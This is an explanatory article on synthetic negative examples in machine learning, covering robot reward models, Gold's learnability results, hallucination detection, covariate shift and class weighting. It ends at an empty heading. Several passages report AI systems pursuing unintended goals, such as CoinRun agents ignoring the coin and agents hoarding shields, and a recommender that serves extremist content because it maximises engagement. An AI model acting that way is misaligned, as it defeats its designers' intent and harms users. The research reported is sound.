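# Synthetic negative examples in machine learning: when they fill gaps in the data and when they only hide a wrong objective

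## What are synthetic negative examples, and why do training sets lack failures?

A synthetic negative example is a failure that developers construct and add to a machine-learning system's training data so that the system learns to reject or avoid it. It might be a video of a successful robot run paired with the wrong instruction, a working program with a bug added, or a false answer to an exam question. Developers build such examples because the finished systems have to deal with many failures, and most training sets are records of success.

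Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, filmed a robot told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot lifted the lid but knocked it into the bowl on the way to the table. Three recent models for scoring robot videos all gave the run high scores, which kept rising through the collision. Two of them did the same for a robot that spilled some nuts beside the plate while pouring them from a cup.

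A common training recipe makes this behaviour easy to understand. Take a video of a successful run with *T* frames, and set the target score for frame *t* at *t*/*T*, so that the score climbs steadily to 1 as the task nears completion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, use this target. If every training video ends in success, a model that tracks only how far the motion has got can fit the targets about as well as a model that checks whether the task is going properly, and nothing in the data separates the two. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained only on successes may give high rewards to the failed runs that turn up later. (The lid case is a little less pure than that. One of the three models was a version of ReWiND, whose training does include invented failures, and it made the same mistake.)

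The *learner* is the model being trained. It may judge behaviour, like the video scorer, or produce it, like the robot's controller. The *training distribution* is the range of cases that the learner's examples are drawn from, along with how often each case occurs. A *coverage gap* is a kind of input or behaviour that matters in use but is absent or very rare in the training data, such as lids hitting bowls. The *objective* is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes it as an expression of how well a model achieves a goal that people have specified.

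The video scorer is also a *reward model*, a model whose scores developers use to train or select another system's behaviour. In robotics, it takes a sequence of camera images and an instruction and returns a score for each moment. Developers then train a robot's controller to maximise the total score, or the controller picks the highest-scoring of several candidate actions, so a scorer that misses collisions can produce a robot that collides with things. Reward models often learn from *preference pairs*, which are two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected.

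### Three uses for an invented failure

Synthetic failures can serve as labelled examples for training a judge model. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) train a model to score robot videos from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the final scene meets every requirement and 1 means no relevant change. They pair a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot with the instruction to clean the pot, which makes the video a complete failure. With an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, the same video counts as partial progress because the robot moved the pepper. Each example has an absolute score, which the model learns to predict.

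A preference pair requires less, because it needs only an ordering. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, cut a clip from a successful run, make a second clip in which some of the action plays backwards, and train the model to choose the forward one. The loss for each pair is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct choice. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and grows without limit as the model becomes confident and wrong. Liang and colleagues used comparisons because failed runs are hard to score in absolute terms, since progress goes up and down and careful frame-by-frame labels are expensive. People can still tell that a failed run is worse than a successful one.

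Most language models are also trained on failures through preference pairs. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) describes two standard ways to use these pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the good and bad responses.

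In the remaining use, developers construct a situation in which failure is likely and pair it with the right response. For example, they might pair a view of the road from a car that has drifted towards the verge with the steering that brings the car back. Strictly speaking, this *synthetic failure situation* is a positive example, because it contains no bad behaviour to reject, but it shows something that good drivers seldom have occasion to demonstrate. It also holds information that a rejected response lacks, since a learner that trains against one wrong steering angle can still choose any of the others, most of which are also wrong.

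### Why the failures are missing

Most demonstrations come from experts, who rarely fail. Lee and colleagues drew on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled archive of about one million real robot demonstrations on 22 types of robot. Every episode they sampled showed a task done successfully, so they gave each one the top mark of 5. A scorer trained only on those episodes could get a perfect result by always answering 5.

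Collecting failures on purpose is slow and sometimes dangerous. A robot has to act out each failure in real time on hardware that can break, while a language model can generate bad text in bulk at no physical risk. Zhang and colleagues add that recording failed runs heavily burdens the human demonstrators, who would have to repeat the work for every existing dataset.

Failures happen in every laboratory, but Tian and colleagues observe that few of them reach public datasets. Most robot learning has worked by imitation, so researchers have had good reason to discard failed runs that they don't want a robot to copy. This makes the remaining data poorly suited to training a model to judge robot runs. Companies also own most of the data on safety-critical driving failures and have released little of it. One exception to the lack of failure data is RoboArena, a project in which people test robot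 controllers at several sites and score each run from 0 to 100. It contains natural failures because its purpose is evaluation, though all of them come from a single robot platform.

Written corpora, by contrast, are full of false claims and bad arguments, but they lack labels identifying them. A language model first trains to predict the next word, and at that stage it learns to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones. Hamdan and Yuret point out that models see examples marked as negative only in the final stage of training.

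The shortage matters because failures are much more common in use than in the data. A robot that learns by trial and error fails constantly at the start. Liang and colleagues note that reward models often have to score these early failures, along with runs in which small errors have compounded into large ones.

### How developers make them

Most constructed failures come from one of six methods, and developers often combine them.

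- Relabel: keep the recording and change the task, as with the pepper and the instruction to clean the pot.
- Truncate: stop a successful video early, so that the task remains unfinished.
- Perturb: alter a good example, for instance by reversing the frames after a robot grasps a cup, so that it seems to drop it.
- Simulate: stage the failure in software, where a collision breaks nothing.
- Prompt a model: have a generative model write a wrong answer, a buggy program or an instruction that the video almost satisfies.
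- Search for the learner's own errors: run the current learner, collect the cases that it gets wrong, and train on those.

How much a model learns from an invented failure depends partly on how close the failure is to a correct example. A *near miss* differs from a correct example in only a few respects. When the question is which substance is a compound and the right answer is table salt, Hamdan and Yuret use "salt water" as a plausible wrong answer and "is playing the piano" as an unrelated one. In their experiments, the model learned more from the plausible wrong answers.

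Near misses are also the easiest negatives to mislabel. A new instruction for an old video may happen to describe what the robot did. The example then has a *false negative label*, which marks acceptable behaviour as a failure. Lee and colleagues use a second model to check every generated example against the scoring rules and discard the doubtful ones. People also checked the labels in their test set. They still do not claim that the training labels are perfect.

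Some researchers avoid the problem by training only on successes. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes a robot reward model that learns from successful runs what change to expect next, then scores a new run by how closely its actual changes match the expected ones in direction and size. The question of whether positive examples alone provide enough information is older than robot learning.

### Toy blocks, shifted roads and hard negatives

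Hamdan and Yuret trace the use of negative examples back to Patrick Winston, whose 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT was *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. Winston's program learned to recognise structures made of toy blocks, storing each one as a network of parts and relations. He later taught the method in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, using an arch. The teacher shows the program an arch and then a near miss, a very similar arrangement without the support relations. Since the two networks differ only there, the program can learn from this single example that support is compulsory. Another near miss adds relations of touch, which teaches the program that those must be absent.

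The speed depends on the teacher's choice of counterexample. If the counterexample had differed from the arch in five ways, the program could not have determined which one disqualified it. *Vision and Description*, a progress report that covers Winston's program, similarly argues that the exact details of one broken chair are of little use, but that the broken rung is worth remembering because it is an essential difference between that chair and a usable one.

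Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van around 1990. An earlier version was trained on 1,200 simulated road scenes, which took about six hours of computing to generate, and more complicated roads would have needed a far more elaborate scene generator. Pomerleau therefore trained the network on live camera images, with the human driver's steering as the correct answer. This created a coverage gap on real roads. Because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, the training data would include no examples of recovering from a drift, which the network would sometimes need to do when it drove alone.

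Pomerleau solved this by shifting and rotating each camera image in software to produce 14 more, showing the road as it would look from a van up to 1.25 metres to one side and up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, a simple steering model calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. Each new image was therefore a synthetic failure situation paired with the right response. With these images, the network learned a road in about five minutes of driving and could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

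The method covered only the variation Pomerleau had built into it. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove back with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. Shifts of about a metre could hardly have prevented this, since they leave the ditch on the same side in every copy.

Object detection had the opposite problem, too many negatives. A pedestrian detector examines a huge number of patches in each photograph. Nearly all of them are background, and most of those are so easy to reject that training on them achieves little. In hard negative mining, for which Hamdan and Yuret cite 2008 work by Felzenszwalb and colleagues, developers run the half-trained detector, collect the background patches it mistakes for pedestrians, and train it again on those. They find these negatives instead of inventing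 them, but the reasoning is close to Winston's: the useful failures lie near the boundary, and the learner's own mistakes show where that boundary currently is.

### Missing information or a wrong objective?

ALVINN's objective was sound because it trained the network to match the correct steering, which was what Pomerleau wanted. The training data lacked some views of the road, and the synthetic images supplied them.

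Rudner and Toner discuss recommendation systems that a social media company trains to maximise engagement. Some users find extremist material highly engaging, so the system learns to serve it to them. If engineers wrote a thousand extremist posts and trained the system to reject them, it might well stop recommending such posts. But the objective would still reward whatever else held those users' attention, and more data about them would only help the system find it. This objective is *misspecified*, meaning that its best solution, even with unlimited data, is not the behaviour its designers want.

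When training on invented failures improves a learner, the examples may have supplied information that the data lacked, or they may have offset an objective that still rewards those failures. Developers see fewer of the failures they constructed in both cases, so testing on those failures alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

The lid and bowl example has a coverage gap, because the data had too few collisions, but it may also have a wrong objective. The target *t*/*T* measures progress through the task, and a robot that bumps the bowl and still delivers the lid to the table has completed the task. If developers added a thousand such videos and scored them by the same rule, the model would learn to give collisions high scores with more confidence.

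## What can a learner never find out from correct examples alone?

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published *Language Identification in the Limit*, which studies a learner that has unlimited time but sees only correct examples. A *language* in Gold's model is any set of items, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the even numbers. The learner has a list of candidate languages. A teacher secretly picks one as the target and presents its members one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every member must appear eventually. After each item the learner guesses a candidate. It *identifies* the target *in the limit* if its guesses settle on the right language after finitely many steps, whether or not it can tell that they have settled.

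Suppose the target is the even numbers. If the learner guesses the multiples of 4, the guess is too small and a 2 or a 6 will soon contradict it, but if the learner guesses all whole numbers, the guess is too large and no correct example will ever contradict it. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, identify this over-generalisation as the central difficulty of learning from correct examples.

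Gold proved that for some collections of sets, no learner can identify every member from correct examples alone. Suppose a learner could do so for the collection containing the set of all even numbers and the finite sets {2}, {2, 4}, {2, 4, 6} and so on. A hostile teacher repeats the number 2 until the learner guesses {2}, which must happen eventually because {2} might be the target. The teacher then alternates 2 and 4 until the learner guesses {2, 4}, adds 6, and continues in the same way. The teacher eventually shows every even number, so the target is the full set of evens, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and so never settles on that set. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) points out that the same is true for the collection of all regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a simple pattern-matching program can recognise.

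The difficulty disappears if the teacher goes through all the whole numbers and labels each one as in or out of the target. The learner can then guess "all even numbers" until the teacher labels an even number as out, and from then on guess the set of members seen so far. Gold's general method works for any *countable* collection, meaning one whose candidates can be put in a numbered list. The learner guesses the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, and each disagrees with it about some item, so the labels eventually eliminate them all.

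### When correct examples are enough

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections of languages a learner can identify without negative examples. Each language needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate within it fully contains. The learner also needs a procedure for finding the tell-tales. Once the learner has seen a language's whole tell-tale, it can guess that language without risking a guess that is too large. In Gold's example, the even numbers have no tell-tale because any finite set of even numbers fits inside one of the finite candidates.

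In another example, the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number *i* is a tell-tale for the multiples of *i*, since any candidate that contains *i* also contains all its multiples. The learner only has to guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that randomly drawn examples are, in general, no more helpful than those chosen by a hostile teacher. If the examples may come from any distribution that covers the target, the same collections remain unlearnable. Stronger assumptions help. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) shows that, under mild conditions, a learner can identify a probability distribution from positive instances alone. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) reviews similar results for a learner that favours the simplest encoding of its input. Roughly,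 if a learner knows how often an item ought to appear, the item's long absence is evidence that it is incorrect.

Inferring that an action is wrong because it is missing from the data would be risky with the training sets described earlier. Pomerleau's human driver seldom if ever demonstrated recovering from a drift, so a learner that made this inference would have concluded that steering back to the middle of the road was a mistake.

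### Detecting false statements

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) apply Gold's model to the false statements that language models produce. The target language *K* is the set of true statements, and *G* is the set of statements that a language model can output. The language model *hallucinates* if *G* contains anything outside *K*. A detector sees the members of *K* one by one, can check whether any item is in *G*, and judges at every step whether the language model hallucinates. It succeeds if its judgments are always right from some point on.

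In the paper's example, each candidate is the set of multiples of a whole number, and *K* is the set of even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, although it leaves out half of *K*. A model that outputs the multiples of 3 does hallucinate, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd. A detector can guess *K* from the smallest number seen, then check the numbers from 1 up to the current step and raise an alarm if any of them is in *G*, the model's set of outputs, but outside the guess.

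Suppose that the teacher's first five numbers are 12, 18, 6, 24 and 2. At step 4 the detector's guess is the multiples of 6, so it wrongly flags the multiples-of-4 model for the number 4. At step 5 the 2 arrives, the guess becomes the even numbers, and that alarm stops for good. The detector flags the multiples-of-3 model from step 3 onwards and never stops, since 3 is not even. (Karbasi and colleagues remark that no detector exists for this collection. That is a slip, because the collection meets Angluin's condition and their own theorem then guarantees a detector.)

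Detection becomes impossible once the candidates also include the finite sets {2}, {2, 4} and so on. Suppose the model outputs all the even numbers. A hostile teacher repeats 2 until the detector raises an alarm, which it must eventually do because the correct set could be {2}. The teacher then adds 4, waits for another alarm, and continues in the same way with 6, 8 and so on. Every even number eventually appears, so the model makes no errors, yet the detector keeps raising alarms forever.

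Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from correct examples is possible exactly when identification is. Any successful identifier can be turned into a detector by the method above, which uses it to guess *K* and then searches for outputs outside the guess. To turn a detector into an identifier, the learner goes through the numbered list of candidates and strikes out any that lack an item the teacher has shown. A remaining candidate may still contain all of *K* plus some false statements, which the learner cannot discover from correct examples. The learner therefore gives each remaining candidate to the detector as if it were a model's output, and the detector eventually flags any that are too large in this way. The learner guesses the first candidate that passes both tests. This guess settles on *K* because each of the finitely many wrong candidates before *K* in the list eventually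 fails one of them. The result is surprising because a yes-or-no verdict on one model looks much easier than a full description of the truth.

With labelled negatives, a very simple method can detect hallucination for every countable collection. Whenever the teacher marks a statement as false, the detector checks whether the model can output it and, if so, raises a permanent alarm. If the model hallucinates, the teacher will eventually mark one of its false statements. The method doesn't use the correct examples, so its reliability depends entirely on the list of negatives.

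### Output that is both valid and broad

Producing correct items is easier than judging them, at least if variety doesn't matter. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, for every countable collection of infinite languages, a learner that sees only correct examples can reach a point after which everything it produces is new and correct. Their method loses variety as it runs, much as a model of the even numbers might end up producing only multiples of 1,000.

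Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a learner could also achieve *breadth*, which means producing every correct item it has not yet seen. They proved that a large class of generators, including any that write one token at a time as language models do, cannot achieve this for collections that are not identifiable. A generator that eventually stops changing still fails even if it is allowed to miss a finite number of items. With negative examples as well, a learner can produce output that is both valid and broad for every countable collection, because it can identify the language by Gold's method and then generate from it.

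The impossibility result concerns complete or nearly complete coverage of the language. Kalavasis and colleagues note that later work by Kleinberg and Fan Wei describes a learner that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the language. So a learner without negative examples can produce much correct output, but it generally cannot find exactly where correct output ends.

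### How much carries over to invented failures

Karbasi et al. and Kalavasis et al. both present their theorems as support for training language models on human feedback. The theorems are a reasonable motivation, but they assume a teacher who eventually labels every item and never makes a mistake. A developer has a finite batch of failures, limited to the kinds someone thought to generate, and some of the labels are wrong. The theorems also concern what a learner could work out, not how it will answer, and a model whose grading rewards guessing may still give answers that it could have detected as doubtful.

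Jain and Kinber (2007), in *Negative Data in Learning Languages*, survey what happens when the learner gets only some of the negatives. A fixed number of arbitrary negatives, however large, adds nothing to what is learnable. In Gold's example the teacher could supply a million odd numbers, which tell the learner nothing because no candidate contains them. Random negatives can do better, and Jain and Kinber describe a collection for which a single random one is enough. A well-chosen negative can be very informative: if the target is {2, 4, 6}, the number 8 shows at once that the target is finite. (Some results for hand-picked negatives are too good to be useful, because the teacher can encode a description of the whole language in the choice of number.)

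Whenever the learner's guess contains items outside the target, a teacher can return one of them as a counterexample. Jain and Kinber show that this is enough for every collection in which a program can decide whether a given item belongs to a given candidate. In Gold's example, the learner guesses all the even numbers, and one counterexample is enough to correct it if the target is finite. This method is the closest formal counterpart to hard negative mining.

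Counterexamples can be too small to help, though. Jain and Kinber also consider a teacher who returns only counterexamples no larger than the largest correct item shown so far, and some collections then become unlearnable again. If the target is {2, 4, 6} and the learner guesses all even numbers, every counterexample is 8 or more, so this teacher can never give one. Failures made by slightly editing successful recordings may have a similar limit when the failures that matter look nothing like the recordings.

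Wrong labels can also break the simple detector described above. If the teacher marks one true statement as false and the model can output that statement, the detector never stops raising an alarm. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a better detector could cope with noisy negatives. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, show that for some collections a single incorrect item among the positives makes valid generation impossible, so one cannot assume that a small amount of noise is harmless.

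These are all worst-case results, and a detector can be useful without being perfect. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a neural network trained only on invented errors in restored images. Its AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.91 and 0.77 on two kinds of invented error, and 0.73 on real errors. It had therefore learned something about real errors from a finite, artificial set.

### Where the new information comes from

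If a program could read the correct examples for any target and output all the incorrect items, correctly labelled, a learner could run it, apply Gold's method to the combined data, and identify every countable collection from correct examples alone. Gold proved that no learner can do this, so no such program exists. For collections where a program *can* compute the full labels from the correct examples, Jain and Kinber observe that extra negatives of the ordinary kind don't help, since the learner could have computed them itself. Real learners have limited computing power and may still benefit from being given these negatives. But if a synthetic negative contains information the learner could not have worked out itself, that information came from outside the correct examples.

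The information in a negative example lies largely in the judgement that it is wrong. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees pairs of items and knows only that exactly one item in each pair is correct. Suppose the target is either all the even numbers or all the odd numbers. One correct example is enough to identify it, but the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6 never are, because each contains one even and one odd number. The paper proves that, with clean data, a learner can identify strictly fewer collections of possible targets from such pairs than from correct examples alone. An altered copy of a good robot video is therefore of little use until something determines which of the two is worse.

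The label on a synthetic example often comes from a rule. Liang and colleagues' reversed clips rely on the rule that undoing progress is worse than making it. That rule is reliable for putting a cup on a shelf, but less so for wiping a table, where a backwards stroke cleans just as well. For Pomerleau's shifted road images, the labels came from a geometric model of steering. A simulator can also work out consequences that nobody listed in advance, such as a collision three seconds after a bad turn. But someone still has to define what counts as a failure, and a simulator that leaves out wet surfaces will not produce failures caused by them.

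Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, analyse systems in which a learner proposes a program, a verifier checks it against a specification and returns a case that the program gets wrong, and the learner tries again. They assume that the verifier's answers are always correct, and find that limiting the size of the counterexamples reduces what a learner with unlimited memory can learn, a result similar to Jain and Kinber's. The information in the counterexamples comes from the specification. If the specification requires a sorting program to return a sorted list but doesn't require that list to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, and the verifier will never produce a counterexample.

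People can recognise failures that nobody has managed to specify, but their time is limited, so it matters what they are asked to do. Bai and colleagues study a learner that can ask whether an item belongs to the target. Any finite number of these questions does not increase the range of collections it can generate from, while an unlimited number lets it identify every countable collection. Finitely many counterexamples can achieve much more, as Jain and Kinber's results show, because whoever supplies a counterexample has searched the learner's whole guess for an error. This suggests that reviewers may contribute more by looking for mistakes in a model's behaviour than by labelling cases the model selects.

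When a language model writes the failures, the information in them comes from its own training, including any corrections people made during it, and may be new to a smaller learner. If the learner writes its own negatives and nothing outside it checks them, they can only repeat its existing judgement. For example, a model asked to invent failed attempts at moving the lid will include knocking the bowl only if it already treats that as a failure.

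## How does a gap in the data differ from a wrong objective?

A trained model can go wrong in three ways, and new information about failures repairs only one of them. The data may have a coverage gap, the objective may be misspecified, or the model may lack the capacity to represent the right answer, as a straight line cannot follow a curve. (Statisticians call this lack of capacity *model misspecification*, which is easy to confuse with a misspecified objective.)

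One way to tell a gap in the data from a wrong objective is to ask whether the error would disappear if the learner had unlimited examples, graded by the same rule and drawn from every situation in which the model will work. Such data would have closed the coverage gap in Pomerleau's steering network, but they would not correct the objective of the recommendation system that maximises engagement. A straight line fitted to a curve would also keep its error. A more flexible model would remove that error, but it would make the recommender's error worse.

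More data from the same distribution may not close a gap. Another thousand hours of competent driving would have done little for Pomerleau's network, which needed examples of new situations, scored by the same objective. If an error persists with such examples in the training data, and the model has ample capacity, the objective has to change.

### What happens when synthetic data join the real data

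Developers usually train on a mixture. Let R_real be the model's average loss on real examples, R_synthetic its average loss on synthetic ones, and a the weight of the synthetic part, between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

(1 − a) × R_real + a × R_synthetic.

*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) analyses training in this form. A developer can count each synthetic example for more or less than a real one, so the weight *a* need not match the number of examples.

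If one solution has the lowest possible loss on both parts, it minimises the sum whatever the value of a, so the synthetic examples don't move the optimum. They can still be very useful, because many other solutions may do equally well on the real data but badly on the synthetic data, and the mixture rules those out.

The theory behind this comes from work on *covariate shift*, in which the inputs have different distributions in training and in use but the right answer to any given input stays the same. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed it in 2000 in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Ye Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) gives a short proof of the favourable case. Suppose a model is scored on each input by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Its average score on any one input is lowest when its probabilities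 equal the true ones. A model with the true probabilities everywhere therefore has the lowest average score on every input, and so also over any mix of inputs.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that when the model can represent the truth, the error of ordinary unweighted training shrinks roughly in proportion to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n. n is the number of examples, I_S measures how much the training inputs reveal about each of the model's parameters, and I_T measures how much each parameter matters in use. The error is large when a parameter matters in use but the training inputs reveal little about it. Correctly labelled synthetic inputs help by raising I_S for those parameters.

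If a model has limited capacity, filling a gap in the data can make it less accurate on the original inputs, even if every synthetic label is correct. Suppose that the true relation is y = x², that the real inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the learner can fit only straight lines. The best line has a mean squared error of 0.006 on those inputs and 1.34 on inputs between 1 and 2, which the data do not cover. Adding an equal number of correct examples between 1 and 2 lowers the error there to 0.09, but raises the error on the original inputs to 0.09, sixteen times what it was. A learner that could fit parabolas would have no error on either range, whatever the mixture of examples.

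Shimodaira found that weighting matters when the model class doesn't contain the truth. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) explains this result and extends it to more flexible models. If the model class contains the truth, any weighting of the inputs leads to the same answer with enough data. Otherwise the model can only approximate the truth, and the weights determine which approximation is best. The usual correction weights each training example by how much more common its input is in use than in training. Gogolashvili and colleagues note that greater capacity brings a model closer to the case where weighting makes no difference. This fits a 2019 finding by Byrd and Lipton that in one deep network the effect of such weights faded as training went on.

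The optimum also moves when the real and synthetic labels follow different rules. Jain and colleagues work through a simple example in which the learner estimates an average by taking a weighted average of the real and synthetic averages. Suppose that individual measurements have a variance of 1, synthetic data are unlimited, and the synthetic average has a squared error of 0.1. With 10 real measurements, the expected squared error is 0.1 for real data alone and 0.05 for an equal mixture, so the flawed synthetic data halve the error. With 1,000 real measurements, the figures are 0.001 and 0.025, so the same mixture makes the error 25 times larger. The best weight for the synthetic average drops from 50% to about 1%.

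Jain and colleagues recommend choosing the weight by measuring error on real examples kept out of training. They find that when the weight is well chosen, even surrogate data that match the real data poorly usually help. This advice is good for a developer who has too few examples of every kind, but less useful when the real data contain no failures, because the developer then has no real failures on which to test any mixture.

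Adding data does not resolve a conflict between real and synthetic labels. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) studies linear models trained one example at a time, with real and synthetic labels that come from different rules. If the synthetic examples keep a fixed share of a randomly mixed dataset, the error never falls below a floor that grows roughly with the square of that share, however much data of both kinds the developer adds. Training on all the synthetic examples first and the real ones afterwards removes this floor. However, Li and Zou assume that the real and synthetic inputs have the same distribution, so the real data can correct every mistake that the synthetic labels introduced. If the real data contained no failures, it could not correct mistakes introduced by invented failures.

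*Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) presents a linear theory in which the value of a synthetic set is the information its inputs add, minus penalties for random noise and systematic error in its labels. The best amount to add may be none, a finite quantity, or as much as possible. But where there are no real data, systematic error can't be detected from the synthetic labels alone, because the same label could be right in one possible world and wrong in another. Some real labelled cases from that region can show whether the synthetic labels are wrong, so it is worth collecting a few real failures even when synthetic ones are easy to produce.

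### CoinRun, a gap with a correct reward

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward. Software generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically endless.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than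 the 55.50% of a baseline agent. It did not seek out the coin, but often got it because it lay on the way.

The reward was correct, since agents would have received it for reaching a coin in the middle of a level just as they did for reaching one at the end. But in training, "get the coin" and "go right" always led to the same place, and going right appears to be easier to learn. No number of extra levels like these would have separated the two goals, so Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. When they changed just 2% of the levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue the coin, and changing more levels helped further.

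CoinRun is a clear example of a coverage gap because the reward function stayed the same. The altered levels were synthetic failure situations, and the existing reward already favored the right response in each. If the designers had rewarded the character for reaching the right-hand wall, moving the coin would not have changed its behavior.

What the agents did is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as the competent pursuit of an unintended goal that happened to give good results in training, and stress that it can occur even when the specification is correct. In one of their games, an agent earns a point for each apple it eats, loses a point whenever a monster hits it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained some agents on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes,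 these agents kept collecting shields after they had destroyed all the monsters, so they ate fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, fixed the problem.

The 25-step agents had eaten some apples and had never earned a point for a shield, so their data already showed that apples earned the reward, but this evidence was too weak to matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) makes this precise for an agent that should look for cheese in a maze but could just go to the corner where the cheese usually is. If the greatest possible reward per maze is 1 and the cheese is somewhere else in 0.1% of the training mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops anywhere within 0.001 of the best possible average may therefore produce that agent.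 This proves only that the agent could learn the wrong goal. Which goal it learns depends on what its network learns easily.

Even unlimited data may leave a gap if the cases that distinguish the intended behavior from a shortcut are rare enough and training is imperfect. Raising the share of those cases is a sound remedy because it doesn't change which agent is best. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, for example, an agent that finds the cheese wherever it is would be best for any mixture of cases. The added cases need enough variety, though. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the usual corner and gradually enlarged that region, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

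Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a way to find cases that expose a wrong goal automatically. A second program chooses training mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, so an agent that ignores the cheese soon gets mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In theory this rules out goal misgeneralisation, and in their experiments it reduced it, though not always to zero. The method assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual mazes too. If it isn't, the program will choose the wrong mazes and the agent will learn the wrong behaviour in them.

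### When extra failures change the price of a mistake

Every altered CoinRun level had one right answer, but a system that screens for failures often has to judge cases that look the same and turn out differently. If 3% of the cases that look a certain way are failures, the best any model can do is assign each of them a 3% risk, and someone has to decide whether that is high enough to raise an alarm.

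Suppose that failures make up 1% of all cases and that missing one does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. If p is the risk of failure, and we count the harm of a false alarm as 1, the average harm is 20p from staying silent and 1 − p from raising an alarm. The alarm is worthwhile when 20p is at least 1 − p, so p must be at least 1/21, or about 4.8%.

Many classifiers raise an alarm only when the risk exceeds 50%, which treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad. On data with 1% failures, such a classifier may never raise one. A developer might lower the threshold to 1/21, which treats a missed failure as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or keep the threshold and add failures to the training data. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the exact rule for making the two equivalent. In this example, each failure has to count 20 times. Out of 10,000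 cases, the 100 failures become 2,000 beside 9,900 ordinary cases, and their share rises to 16.8%. A group of similar cases that had one failure for every 20 ordinary cases now has 20 for every 20, so the model estimates a true risk of 1/21 as 50% and the decisions are the same as with the lower threshold.

Developers more often balance the classes so that failures make up half the data. Here that means counting each failure 99 times, so the classifier acts as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

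| Weight of each failure | Failures' share of the data | True risk that triggers an alarm | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 20 | 16.8% | 4.8% | 20 |
| 99 | 50% | 1% | 99 |

For 100 cases with a true risk of 3%, raising an alarm every time produces 97 false alarms. Raising none produces 3 misses, which are as bad as 60 false alarms, so raising none is better. The balanced classifier raises the alarm anyway because it treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody chose this weight; it is the ratio of ordinary cases to failures in the original data. In a dataset with 0.1% failures, balancing would have made it 999.

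Adding only failures raises the proportion of failures among cases that look alike, which changes the risk the model should predict for them, even though every added label is correct. This is consistent with the result about covariate shift, which concerns changes only in how common certain inputs are. The real and synthetic parts of the mixture then have different optima, and the weight a sets the compromise between them. If failures never looked like ordinary cases, every true risk would be 0 or 1, and copying failures would not move the optimum.

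Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then working out the best decision from the estimated risks. This makes the judgment of how serious a miss is explicit, so people can debate it and change it without retraining. But some learners give poor probability estimates, so a developer has to find the decision threshold by experiment. And Elkan notes that when failures are rare, a standard method for simplifying decision trees may reduce the tree to "always predict the common class".

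### SMOTE and damaged probabilities

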